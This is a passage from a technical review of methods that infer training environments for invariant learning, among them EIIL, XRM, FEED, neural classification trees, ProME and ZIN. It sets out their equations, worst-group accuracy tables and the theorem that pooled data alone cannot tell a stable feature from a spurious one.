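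Its frontend has a shared encoder $\Psi$, which computes features from the input, and several output heads $f^e$, one for each environment. Each head predicts the label in its own way. An example belongs to the environment whose head predicts it best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau)},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. With squared error and $\tau = 2\sigma^2$, this is the membership formula of the mixture of regressions with equal cluster weights. Dropping the weights helps rare groups. In the earlier example with two lines, the point $(0.5, -0.5)$ lay exactly on the rare line but had only a 45% chance of joining its cluster. With equal weights, the chance is 88%.

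The main training loss for the frontend depends on $p_i$, the probability of example $i$'s most likely environment:

$$L_{\text{ED}} = \sum_i w_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

It rewards confident assignments. The frontend can raise the winning head's probability by improving that head on the example or by making the other heads worse on it, so the heads come to encode different relations between features and label. The weight $w_i$ is larger for examples in small environments, up to a cap.

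The frontend's other two losses are the label-independence loss and the feedback penalty described earlier. Removing the label-independence loss cut worst-case accuracy on the resampled census data to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's.

Training begins with ERM on the encoder and one head. The frontend and backend then alternate. The frontend assigns environments and updates itself while the invariant predictor stays frozen, and the backend then trains that predictor on the new environments with the IRMv1 penalty. Only the backend's predictor is used at test time.

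Huang and colleagues compared EDNIL with the sequential method of Creager and colleagues and with IRM given ideal environments. These environments separate the examples by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label. The table shows accuracy under the hardest test condition.

| Task | ERM | Environment inference | EDNIL | IRM with ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
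| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| SNLI, misleading second sentence | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

On Colored MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped, EDNIL matched IRM given ideal environments, so better environments could not have added much. On Waterbirds, EDNIL gained 5.8 points over ERM, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs. The Waterbirds training data also included most of the standard validation set, which has far more birds on mismatched backgrounds, so the ERM baseline is higher than usual.

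SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and the task is to decide which. The wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer, and a model that saw only that sentence was right about 68% of the time. EDNIL gained 1.9 points on the pairs where the wording suggests the wrong answer. The gain with ideal environments was only 4.3 points, so most of the weakness on these pairs comes from something other than the inferred environments. All these results are from 2022 and use networks that are now old.

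A regression test shows that dropping a useful but unreliable feature can reduce accuracy. The test used a scrambled, non-linear version of the data from the earlier selection experiment. On data like the training set, ERM's mean squared error was 0.77 and EDNIL's was 1.97. When the spurious relation was reversed, ERM's error rose to 5.43 and EDNIL's only to 2.25. KerHRM was in between both times, at 1.25 and 3.61.

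EDNIL assumes that stable features produce the label, that the label produces the spurious features, and that the environment affects only the second step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow this pattern, and that the network may then miss some biases.

### How many environments should the frontend look for?

With either method, the user has to choose the number of environments in advance. Liu and colleagues tried KerHRM with two, three, four and five clusters on data with two true environments, and the choice made little difference to accuracy. The clustering converged more slowly when the number was far from two.

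On Colored MNIST, EDNIL also worked with anywhere from two to five environments. Huang and colleagues found that the surplus heads became redundant. Each had a moderate, nearly constant loss across examples, so it rarely had the lowest loss on any of them, and two of the five heads were assigned almost all the examples. An extra head also adds little overhead, because the heads share one encoder.

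*Coping with Change* (2023) applies invariant learning to fine-grained image classification, where the classes look very similar, and infers the environments by soft k-means clustering of the network's features. The researchers also tried a competing way to divide the images. It gave similar results with few environments, but with many it brought no improvement or made the results worse. They suggest this was because each environment then held too few images.

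The method works with few environments. This seems to conflict with the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which requires more environments than spurious dimensions. The tests are probably easy in this respect. Colored MNIST has one spurious attribute, and two environments are enough to expose it. We can learn little from these experiments about data with a dozen separate shortcuts, where two clusters might expose the strongest and leave the others looking stable.

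### Keeping the inferred groups in the finished model

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a *neural classification tree*, a network with a separate output head for each inferred group, instead of searching for a single invariant predictor. The finished model keeps these heads, so each prediction comes with an estimate of which hidden group the example belongs to.

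In the first iteration, the tree has one node per class, and the network trains for only one to three passes through the data. Examples it classifies correctly move to the "easy" child of their node, and the rest move to the "hard" child. An example in node $\ell$ moves to node $2\ell + d$, where $d$ is 1 if the network misclassified it and 0 otherwise. A two-class task therefore has two nodes in the first iteration, four in the second and eight in the third.

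Each iteration has two phases. Phase 1 freezes the existing network and trains only the new heads to predict which node an example belongs to. Phase 2 fine-tunes the whole network, with an extra loss that keeps the parent heads accurate. The new nodes then split in the same way, for up to three iterations. If a hard node has fewer than 20 examples, the method merges it back into its easy sibling.

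Garg and colleagues choose the depth without group labels by dividing the validation examples among the four groups the tree predicts and measuring accuracy in the worst one. They stop if this score falls by more than chance would explain, and keep the iteration with the highest score. The score tracked true worst-group accuracy closely on three benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.92) but poorly on one (0.43).

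A new example goes through all the final heads at once. The head with the highest output determines both the class and the easy-or-hard path.

The method relies on a briefly trained network following the spurious feature. Suppose that feature agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the first model follows it except in a share $\epsilon$. Minority examples then make up

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

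of its mistakes. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, that is 72%, compared with 5% of the data.

In the experiments, the hard landbird node captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird node captured 74.4% of waterbirds on land. These figures measure how much of each minority reaches its node, not how pure the node is. The easy landbird node captured 92.3% of landbirds on land, and the other 7.7% went elsewhere. At these rates, the training set's hard landbird node would contain about 150 landbirds on water and up to 270 on land.

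Garg and colleagues compared the tree with eight other methods on five benchmarks. Four of these were ERM, Group DRO, environment inference and GEORGE. The others were Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified; Correct-n-Contrast, which pulls together the features of same-class examples from different inferred groups; deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data; and ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks that use it. "Few 8s" is a digit task in which 8 is rare in training, and "five colours" is a five-class version of Colored MNIST.

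| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Few 8s | Five colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 78.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | 97.1% | – |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| Environment inference | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 72.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% | 74.5% |
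| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% | – |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 76.4% |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 72.9% |

The tree's best result is on CelebA, where its score is the highest of any method without group labels and close to that of deep feature reweighting. On Waterbirds, the tree beat two methods that use validation labels but scored 4.5 points below ExMap, which uses none. On the digit tasks, it did no better than ERM when 8s were rare, and GEORGE beat it on both. On the fifth benchmark, a set of skin photographs, the tree ranked first by a margin too small to matter. It scored 0.880 and ERM 0.875 on the cases for which doctors had ordered a biopsy, where 1 means that every malignant image ranks above every benign one.

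Almost all the gain came from the first split. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 18.6% after the first iteration, 87.8% after the second and 86.8% after the third. On CelebA it rose from 23.7% to 86.1%, then fell to 82.0%. Accuracy is deliberately low after the first iteration, which is meant only to produce informative mistakes. Comparing the second and third iterations is a fairer test of whether repetition helps, and the third was slightly or clearly worse on all four benchmarks in the table.

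The second phase of training was essential. When the researchers trained only the heads, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.0% to 42.3%. Training was also less stable than it appears from the main results. On the five-colour digits, the main results vary by about 3 points between runs, but a separate set of three runs with the default merging rule averaged 54.5% after the second iteration, with a standard deviation of 30.9 points.

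Garg and colleagues' theoretical argument for separate heads is flawed. In their Gaussian model, the spurious feature averages +2 or −2 and the core feature +1 or −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best single linear classifier gets 15.9% of the worst group wrong, while separate classifiers for the easy and hard examples would each get only 1.3% wrong. But choosing between them requires knowing whether a new example is easy or hard, which the tree has to infer from the same two features. If it picks the group whose average is nearest, the sign of the core feature alone determines the class, and the error is 15.9% again. The gains more likely come from rebalancing, because training gives small nodes extra weight or resamples them.

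Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the tree fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn. This happened to a mild degree with the rare 8s. The first model already recognised many of them, so those went to the easy node along with the common digits.

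## Can a biased model's mistakes reveal the sub-populations?

A model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them will usually misclassify a waterbird on land. Its mistakes therefore tend to be the examples on which the shortcut fails, which are the ones a frontend needs to separate from the rest. The neural classification tree uses these mistakes as a signal, as did many earlier methods. One of the first was environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the sequential method of Creager and colleagues that earlier sections compared with the loop.

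### How EIIL divides the data

EIIL has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, normally by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Search for the division into two environments that gives the frozen model the largest IRMv1 penalty.
3. Train a new model from scratch on those environments, using IRM, Group DRO or another backend.

IRM keeps the environments fixed and adjusts the model to make the penalty small. The second step of EIIL keeps the model fixed and adjusts the environments to make the penalty large:

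$$\max_{q} \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \Phi, q) \right\|, \qquad \tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the reference model, and $q_i(e)$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. The algorithm starts with random probabilities and improves them by gradient steps. It then assigns each example to one environment, drawn at random according to that example's probabilities.

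With two classes, the search objective is highest when one environment holds all the reference model's mistakes and the other holds all its correct answers. Let the label $y_i$ be 0 or 1, let $s_i$ be the reference model's score for example $i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of class 1 that the score implies. With cross-entropy loss, the example contributes $g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,s_i$ to the gradient, which is negative if the model classifies the example correctly and positive if it does not. In an environment that contains both kinds of example, the contributions partly cancel, which lowers the objective.

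Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour and is 85% confident in the label that colour indicates. Its score is 1.73 or −1.73, and each correct answer contributes −0.26 and each mistake 1.47. This model is wrong exactly when colour disagrees with the label, so separating its mistakes from its correct answers also separates the images by whether colour and label agree.

Creager and colleagues measure how informative a division is by the *sufficiency gap*:

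$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_2]\,\Big|.$$

This measure is the difference between the environments in the average label of examples with the same reference output. If green indicates label 1, 90% of green images have that label in one of the original environments and 80% in the other, so the gap is 0.1. After the images are divided by agreement, the figures are 100% and 0%, which gives the largest possible gap, 1. Any classifier that uses colour would then need opposite rules in the two environments.

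| Division of Colored MNIST | EIIL's objective | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| The two original environments | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Whether colour agrees with the label | 0.44 | 1 |
| The label itself | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows that a division by label also reaches the maximum gap, although it is useless for finding stable features. EIIL's objective gives this division a score of zero, because the mistakes and correct answers within each label cancel out.

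### The confidence-bin shortcut

The gradient search is slow on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues also propose a faster method, which groups examples into bins by the reference model's confidence and assigns the two labels in each bin to different environments. This maximises the sufficiency gap within every bin but does not determine which label should go to which environment.

With the colour-based reference model, 1,000 Colored MNIST images fall into two bins:

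| Bin | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model predicts 1 | 425 | 75 |
| Reference model predicts 0 | 75 | 425 |

If label 1 goes to the first environment in both bins, each environment contains 500 images that all share one label. If the second bin uses the opposite assignment, the first environment contains the 850 images that the reference model gets right, and the second contains the 150 it gets wrong. Both assignments have a gap of 1, but only the second assignment helps the backend.

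Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions tie for best. They also prove a close link between the gap and the IRMv1 penalty, but the proof calculates the penalty separately within each bin. EIIL's actual objective first adds up the contributions from all bins, so it can rule out the division by label, while the shortcut can't.

### What the inferred environments achieved

The main results, from 2021, compare EIIL with ERM and with a backend that used the recorded labels (IRM for Colored MNIST and Group DRO for the other two tasks). The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, and its groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

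| Task | ERM | EIIL | Backend with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL's lead over IRM is about the size of the variation between runs (2.7 points for EIIL and 2.3 for IRM), so it is weak evidence that inferred environments beat the original ones, though the result is good evidence that they can replace the originals. On Waterbirds, EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, and average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The two rare groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, mostly ended up in the same environment.

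CivilComments has 269,038 training examples, so Creager and colleagues used the confidence bins there. The bins separated the reference model's mistakes from its correct answers, and EIIL closed about two thirds of the gap to Group DRO.

On Adult-Confounded, the resampled census data, ERM reached 31.1% and EIIL reached 78.8%. Adversarially reweighted learning, which trains a second network to find examples that should get more weight, reached 61.3%.

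Creager and colleagues call the results an optimistic view of invariant learning, because they reused settings that earlier researchers had tuned with some validation data. For CivilComments, they tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL depends on the reference model making mistakes that reveal the sub-populations. The Colored MNIST experiment in which Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels also tests this. Colour is assigned using the label after flipping, so it predicts the label with 85% accuracy in the pooled training data whatever share is flipped, while shape becomes more accurate as fewer labels are flipped.

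When more than 20% of labels were flipped, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM given the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM performed well and EIIL failed.

The reason is clearest when 5% of labels are flipped. Shape then predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, so ERM mostly relies on shape, and most of its mistakes are on images with flipped labels. Separating exactly those images from the rest gives the shape split described earlier, which makes shape look spurious. The backend therefore keeps colour, and EIIL replaces ERM's good classifier with a very bad one.

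Creager and colleagues then replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded classifier that used only colour. EIIL now did well at every noise level. Nothing else had changed, so the reference model had caused the earlier failure.

Waterbirds has the opposite problem, because ERM can learn *too much* there. A fully trained network classifies every training image correctly, so there are no mistakes to separate. Every contribution $g_i$ to EIIL's objective is then negative, and the total is the same however the search divides the images.

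Creager and colleagues found that partly trained reference models worked better on this dataset than fully trained ones. They suspect that ERM picks up easy features such as background colour early in training. The experiment by Sagawa and colleagues supports this, since their model misclassified almost all of the worst group after a single pass through the data.

But the user has to know when to stop training the reference model. Pezeshki and colleagues show that a frontend of this kind, followed by Group DRO, reaches 79% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds if that training stops at exactly the right time, and 68% if it does not. Researchers usually choose the stopping time using validation examples that have group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without those labels. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to a first model's mistakes. Learning from Failure trains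 a biased and a less biased network side by side, and uses their relative losses to weight the examples.

| Method | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 53.0% |

Without validation group labels, EIIL did worse than ordinary training (ERM) on both datasets. ERM without those labels scored 66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on CelebA in the same comparison. The ERM figures come from new runs, and those for EIIL and the other two methods come from earlier publications. The frontend seems to need group labels to choose its reference model, although it was supposed to remove the need for them.

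Creager and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. If the validation data contain the kind of shift the user expects, the user could pick a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between training and validation. This still requires a second dataset that differs from the training data in the right way.

### XRM: two networks that reinforce each other's bias

Other methods limit what the first model can learn by using a very small network, strong regularisation or only a few passes through the data. Each of these limits needs tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM), published in versions from 2023 and 2024, to find environments without using group labels, even for tuning.

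XRM first splits the training data into random halves and trains one network on each. Each network also makes predictions for the half it did not train on. A network that memorises its training images can get all of them right, but it can't use memorisation to avoid mistakes on the held-out half.

Holding out data isn't enough, however. An ordinary network gets roughly 60% of the waterbirds on land right at test, so its mistakes would miss more than half of them. XRM therefore makes the networks more biased by changing the training labels. At each step, it replaces an example's label with the class $\hat y$ that the held-out network predicts, with probability

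$$\left(p_{\hat y} - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1},$$

where $p_{\hat y}$ is that network's confidence and $C$ is the number of classes. For two classes this is $2p_{\hat y} - 1$, so a prediction with 50% confidence never changes a label and one with 95% confidence does so 90% of the time. The correction for the number of classes keeps random early guesses from flipping many labels.

If the first network's half of the data includes a waterbird on land, and the second network confidently predicts "landbird", XRM will probably relabel the image to match. The first network then trains on an image with a land background and the label "landbird", which strengthens its reliance on the background and makes its predictions for the other half more biased. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber".

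After training, XRM returns to the original labels. It puts an example in the "mistake" environment if either network misclassifies it, and in the other environment if both are right. The same rule works for validation examples, which neither network has seen. Combining the two environments with the class labels produces groups for Group DRO. XRM tunes the networks by choosing the settings that leave the most labels flipped at the end.

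On Waterbirds, nearly all the flipped labels belonged to the two rare groups, and the mistake environment contained no landbirds on land. Pezeshki and colleagues removed each component in turn and found that XRM needs both the held-out halves and the label flipping.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for Group DRO with three sources of groups. MultiNLI is another dataset of sentence pairs, and MetaShift and ImagenetBG are image datasets.

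| Dataset | Class labels only | Recorded groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImagenetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Over all seven datasets, XRM's groups averaged 78.1% and the recorded groups 70.1%. XRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the recorded environments differ too little for Group DRO to stop relying on colour. Without that dataset, XRM's groups averaged 79.5% and the recorded groups 80.1%, which is still a strong result for XRM because it uses no group labels.

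The first column shows that using only class labels as groups barely helps on Waterbirds (67.3%, against 66.4% for ERM), so a frontend whose confidence bins end up sorting examples by label gains almost nothing there.

XRM's groups were less reliable with other backends. When the backend discarded examples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with the recorded groups. On Waterbirds, it was 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with the recorded groups. This is possibly because this backend relies heavily on the smallest inferred group, so a small or badly mixed group can leave it with little useful data.

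XRM also had close competitors. On Waterbirds, again without group labels, two other methods, BAM and learning to split, reached 89.1% and 86.1%, although one run of learning to split took 20 hours, compared with 10 minutes for XRM. Pezeshki and colleagues report 86.1% for XRM in another version of their paper, so small differences between these methods mean little.

XRM also helped on DomainBed, where the environments are whole collections of images. Pezeshki and colleagues combined it with CORAL, a backend that matches feature statistics across environments. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy in the worst test environment was 49.4% with XRM's environments, 49.3% with the recorded ones, and 46.7% for ERM.

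The most direct test of whether XRM shares EIIL's weakness is a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled training data and colour only 75%. This makes shape the better predictor, which is the condition that misleads EIIL. XRM with Group DRO reached 82% test accuracy, close to the ceiling of 85%, while ERM reached 67%. XRM succeeds because networks learn colour faster even when it is less accurate, and the label flipping amplifies whatever they learn first. For the same reason, it fails when colour is the stable feature, and there is no way to tell from pooled data alone which feature is stable.

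XRM's mistakes can also point to shortcuts that nobody has labelled. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the planes that both networks recognised were mostly in blue skies and the deer were on green landscapes, while the misclassified images were less typical. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on background colour, which is plausible. But an unusual pose or a poor photograph can also cause a confident mistake, so the images in this environment are only possible evidence of a shortcut and need a closer look.

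### FEED: a loss that favours easy examples

FEED, short for frustratingly easy environment discovery, tries to make a single reference model more biased. It replaces cross-entropy with a generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(x, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,a}}{a},$$

where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct label and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $a$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $a$, each example's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^{\,a}$. With $a = 0.7$, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example with $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p_y = 0.1$. The model therefore learns mainly from examples that it already finds easy, and early in training those tend to be the ones that follow the shortcut.

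FEED also stops the model from memorising the exceptions. It randomly splits the data into two equal environments and trains the model on the first. After each pass, it reassigns *all* the examples. Those that the model predicts better than a copy with reversed predictions go into the first environment, and the rest go into the second. With two classes, this means sorting them by whether the model is right. The next pass uses only the new first environment, so the training data become steadily more biased.

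On Colored MNIST, FEED separated the images exactly by whether colour matched the label. EIIL came close, with colour matching the label in about 93% of one environment and 9% of the other. FEED found the same split when only 10% of the labels were flipped and shape predicted the label better than colour did, but EIIL could not create useful environments in that setting.

FEED separated the groups less cleanly on Waterbirds. It put 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land into the second environment, and most of the other six had backgrounds that looked like water. But it also put 195 waterbirds on water into the second environment, so only about a fifth of the waterbirds in that environment were on land.

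A harder test replaced colour with a small square in the corner of a grayscale digit. The square resembles the strokes of a digit, so it is not much easier to learn than the digit itself. FEED still found a useful division, but only with the first redistribution delayed by a few passes. When ordinary cross-entropy replaced the generalised loss, FEED sorted the images by label.

### Reference models in 2025 and 2026

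EIIL is still used as a component. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) proposes a new backend and takes its environments from EIIL when no labels are available. Other recent work tries to rely less on the first model's mistakes. *Let Samples Speak* uses distances between features instead, but it has to skip any class where this leaves one of the two groups empty, which can happen when the spurious feature is weak.

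The neural classification tree still uses mistakes, and its results on CelebA show that these can mix sub-populations. Garg and colleagues found that the hard node for blond hair received 73.3% of blond men, while the easy node received 74.2% of blond women. The training set has far more blond women, so at these rates the hard node would contain about 1,000 blond men and as many as 5,900 blond women. They acknowledge that severe imbalance can have this effect. The node may still be useful, because men would make up at least 15% of it but are only 6% of blond people in the training set.

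Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, object to the separate reference model itself. Its mistakes reflect the features *it* learned, and the final model may learn different ones. ProME therefore takes the environments from the network it is training. After five passes of ordinary training, it calculates the average feature vector of each class and gives every example a margin:

$$s(x; y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{other}}),$$

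where $\phi(x)$ is the example's feature vector and $\mu_y$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ are the averages for its own class and the other class. A waterbird on land should have a low margin. ProME divides the examples at the median margin and continues training with the IRMv1 and risk-variance penalties.

Splitting the training set at the median margin gives two environments of equal size, but it limits how different they can be. Mismatched birds make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so even with a perfect ranking they would make up only 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report 68%, but for test images, where mismatches are much more common.

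They compared several versions of the first stage on Waterbirds and applied the same repair to each, keeping the network's features and refitting its last layer on validation examples with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the environments | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The network in training, by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
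| The network in training, by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| A separate frozen network, by margin | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| The network in training, by margin, with no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Before the repair, taking environments from the network being trained gave results about ten points better than taking them from the frozen network. The frozen network's environments seem to have done slightly worse than using no penalty, but the four-point difference is uncertain because results vary by more than three points between runs. Sorting by loss, the older kind of signal, worked at least as well as the new margin.

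After the repair, all four versions were within 1.3 points of each other, and the version with no penalty did as well as the main one. Pezeshki and colleagues had already noted that retraining the last layer on a small set of examples with group labels is enough to get excellent worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the frontend's choice of environments hardly matters if the user has such a set.

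## Can pooled data alone tell a stable feature from a spurious one?

Reference-model methods treat the feature a network learns first as spurious, so they fail when that feature is stable. No algorithm given only inputs and labels could remove this weakness. Lin and colleagues showed this in 2022 with two processes that generate the same pooled data but have different stable features.

### Two processes with the same pooled data

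The example has the structure of Colored MNIST. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each image has two binary features, shape and colour, whose errors are independent. Each process has two environments of equal size.

- In the *shape-stable* process, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- In the *colour-stable* process, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

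The table shows how often each combination occurs, where "right" means that the feature agrees with the label.

| Data | Both right | Only shape right | Only colour right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-stable, colour right 80% | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Shape-stable, colour right 90% | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| Colour-stable, shape right 80% | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
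| Colour-stable, shape right 70% | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| Either process, pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

The environments all differ, but the two processes have the same average, so a learner that sees only pooled examples cannot tell them apart, however many it collects. If it relies on shape, it is right for one process and wrong for the other. The pooled row could also come from a single source in which neither relation changes, and then the best model would use both features.

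### The general theorem

The same problem arises far beyond this example. Suppose stable features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$ generate a pooled distribution $P(X, Y)$. Lin and colleagues prove that a different process, in which at least one feature from $X_s$ is stable, generates the same distribution.

With one stable feature, the proof amounts to writing the joint distribution in two orders:

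$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid X_v, Y) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid X_s, Y).$$

The left side describes a process where $X_v$ comes first and produces the label. On the right, $X_s$ comes first and produces the label, and $X_v$ follows. The proof shows that the right side is a real process by drawing a uniform random number at each step and taking the matching quantile of the conditional distribution. If there are several stable features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious features.

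In this theorem, a feature is "stable" if it is a direct cause of the label. The theorem allows causes to act in any way, so an assumption about the form of the mechanism could distinguish the stable feature from the spurious one. The theorem implies that a method that succeeds on one dataset would fail on another with the same pooled distribution, not that it must fail on any particular dataset. The shape-and-colour example includes environments for the reversed process, which the proof does not construct.

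### The colour-or-shape experiment

Lin and colleagues tested this on images by building a reversed version of Colored MNIST, in which colour is stable and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The first two rows of the table are calculated, and the others are measured test accuracies.

| Method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
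| Always follow shape | 75% | 10% |
| Always follow colour | 10% | 85% |
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

On both tasks, EIIL behaves much like a model that follows shape, while ERM and Learning from Failure behave like ones that follow colour. Only IRM changes which feature it follows between tasks, because it receives the environment labels. A better compromise would not help the other methods much, since by the probabilities above, no single classifier could guarantee more than about 55% accuracy on both test sets.

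### Assumptions that pooled data cannot check

Methods without environment labels still do well in many published tests. Lin and colleagues attribute this to built-in assumptions that happen to suit those tests. Heterogeneous risk minimisation needs spurious features to differ more between clusters than stable ones do. EIIL and similar methods need a first model that relies heavily, or entirely, on spurious features.

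Both assumptions hold in the shape-stable process and fail in the colour-stable one. The two processes produce the same pooled data, so no statistical test on those data can show whether an assumption holds. A user can check what a reference model has learned, for instance by recolouring some images and seeing whether its predictions change. A change would show that the model uses colour, but not that using colour is a mistake.

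The missing information has to come from somewhere else. An expert may know that colour is irrelevant, or a second dataset may show that its relation to the label has changed. Another source is auxiliary information, meaning extra variables recorded with each example, such as time or place.

### ZIN: environments from auxiliary information

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, infers environments from the auxiliary information $Z$ and from nothing else. A function $\rho$ takes $Z$ and returns the probabilities that the example belongs to each of $K$ environments. The full problem is

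$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ computes the features, $\omega$ is one classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ weights each example's loss by its probability of belonging to environment $k$. Each bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if it had its own classifier. If the features are stable, the loss would not fall. The maximisation searches for the division with the largest total reduction in loss, and the minimisation searches for features that keep this reduction small under any division.

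Suppose every image in the shape-and-colour example has a date that reveals its environment. With $\lambda = 30$, unlimited data and ideal classifiers, the objective has the following values in bits. In each column, the option with the lowest value minimises the objective.

| Features used | Shape-stable process | Colour-stable process |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| Colour | 1.04 | 0.61 |
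| Both | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The objective now selects the right feature in each process. The penalty has to be strong because the spurious relation changes only slightly across the dates. With $\lambda$ below about 24, the objective would select both features in the shape-stable process.

The experiments use a simpler procedure, which replaces the brackets with squared gradients like those in IRMv1 and splits the optimisation into two stages. The first stage trains an ordinary ERM model while fitting $\rho$ to find the division with the largest penalty. The second fixes that division and trains the invariant model. In practice ZIN is therefore close to EIIL, which also uses a biased model to find the division, except that $\rho$ can depend only on $Z$. The guarantees apply to the full problem, not to this simpler procedure.

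### The two conditions on auxiliary information

The guarantees require two conditions that EDNIL also assumes, applied to divisions based on $Z$. The *preserving* condition is that no such division helps predict the label once the stable features are known. The *distinguishing* condition is that, for each spurious feature, at least one such division helps predict the label from that feature.

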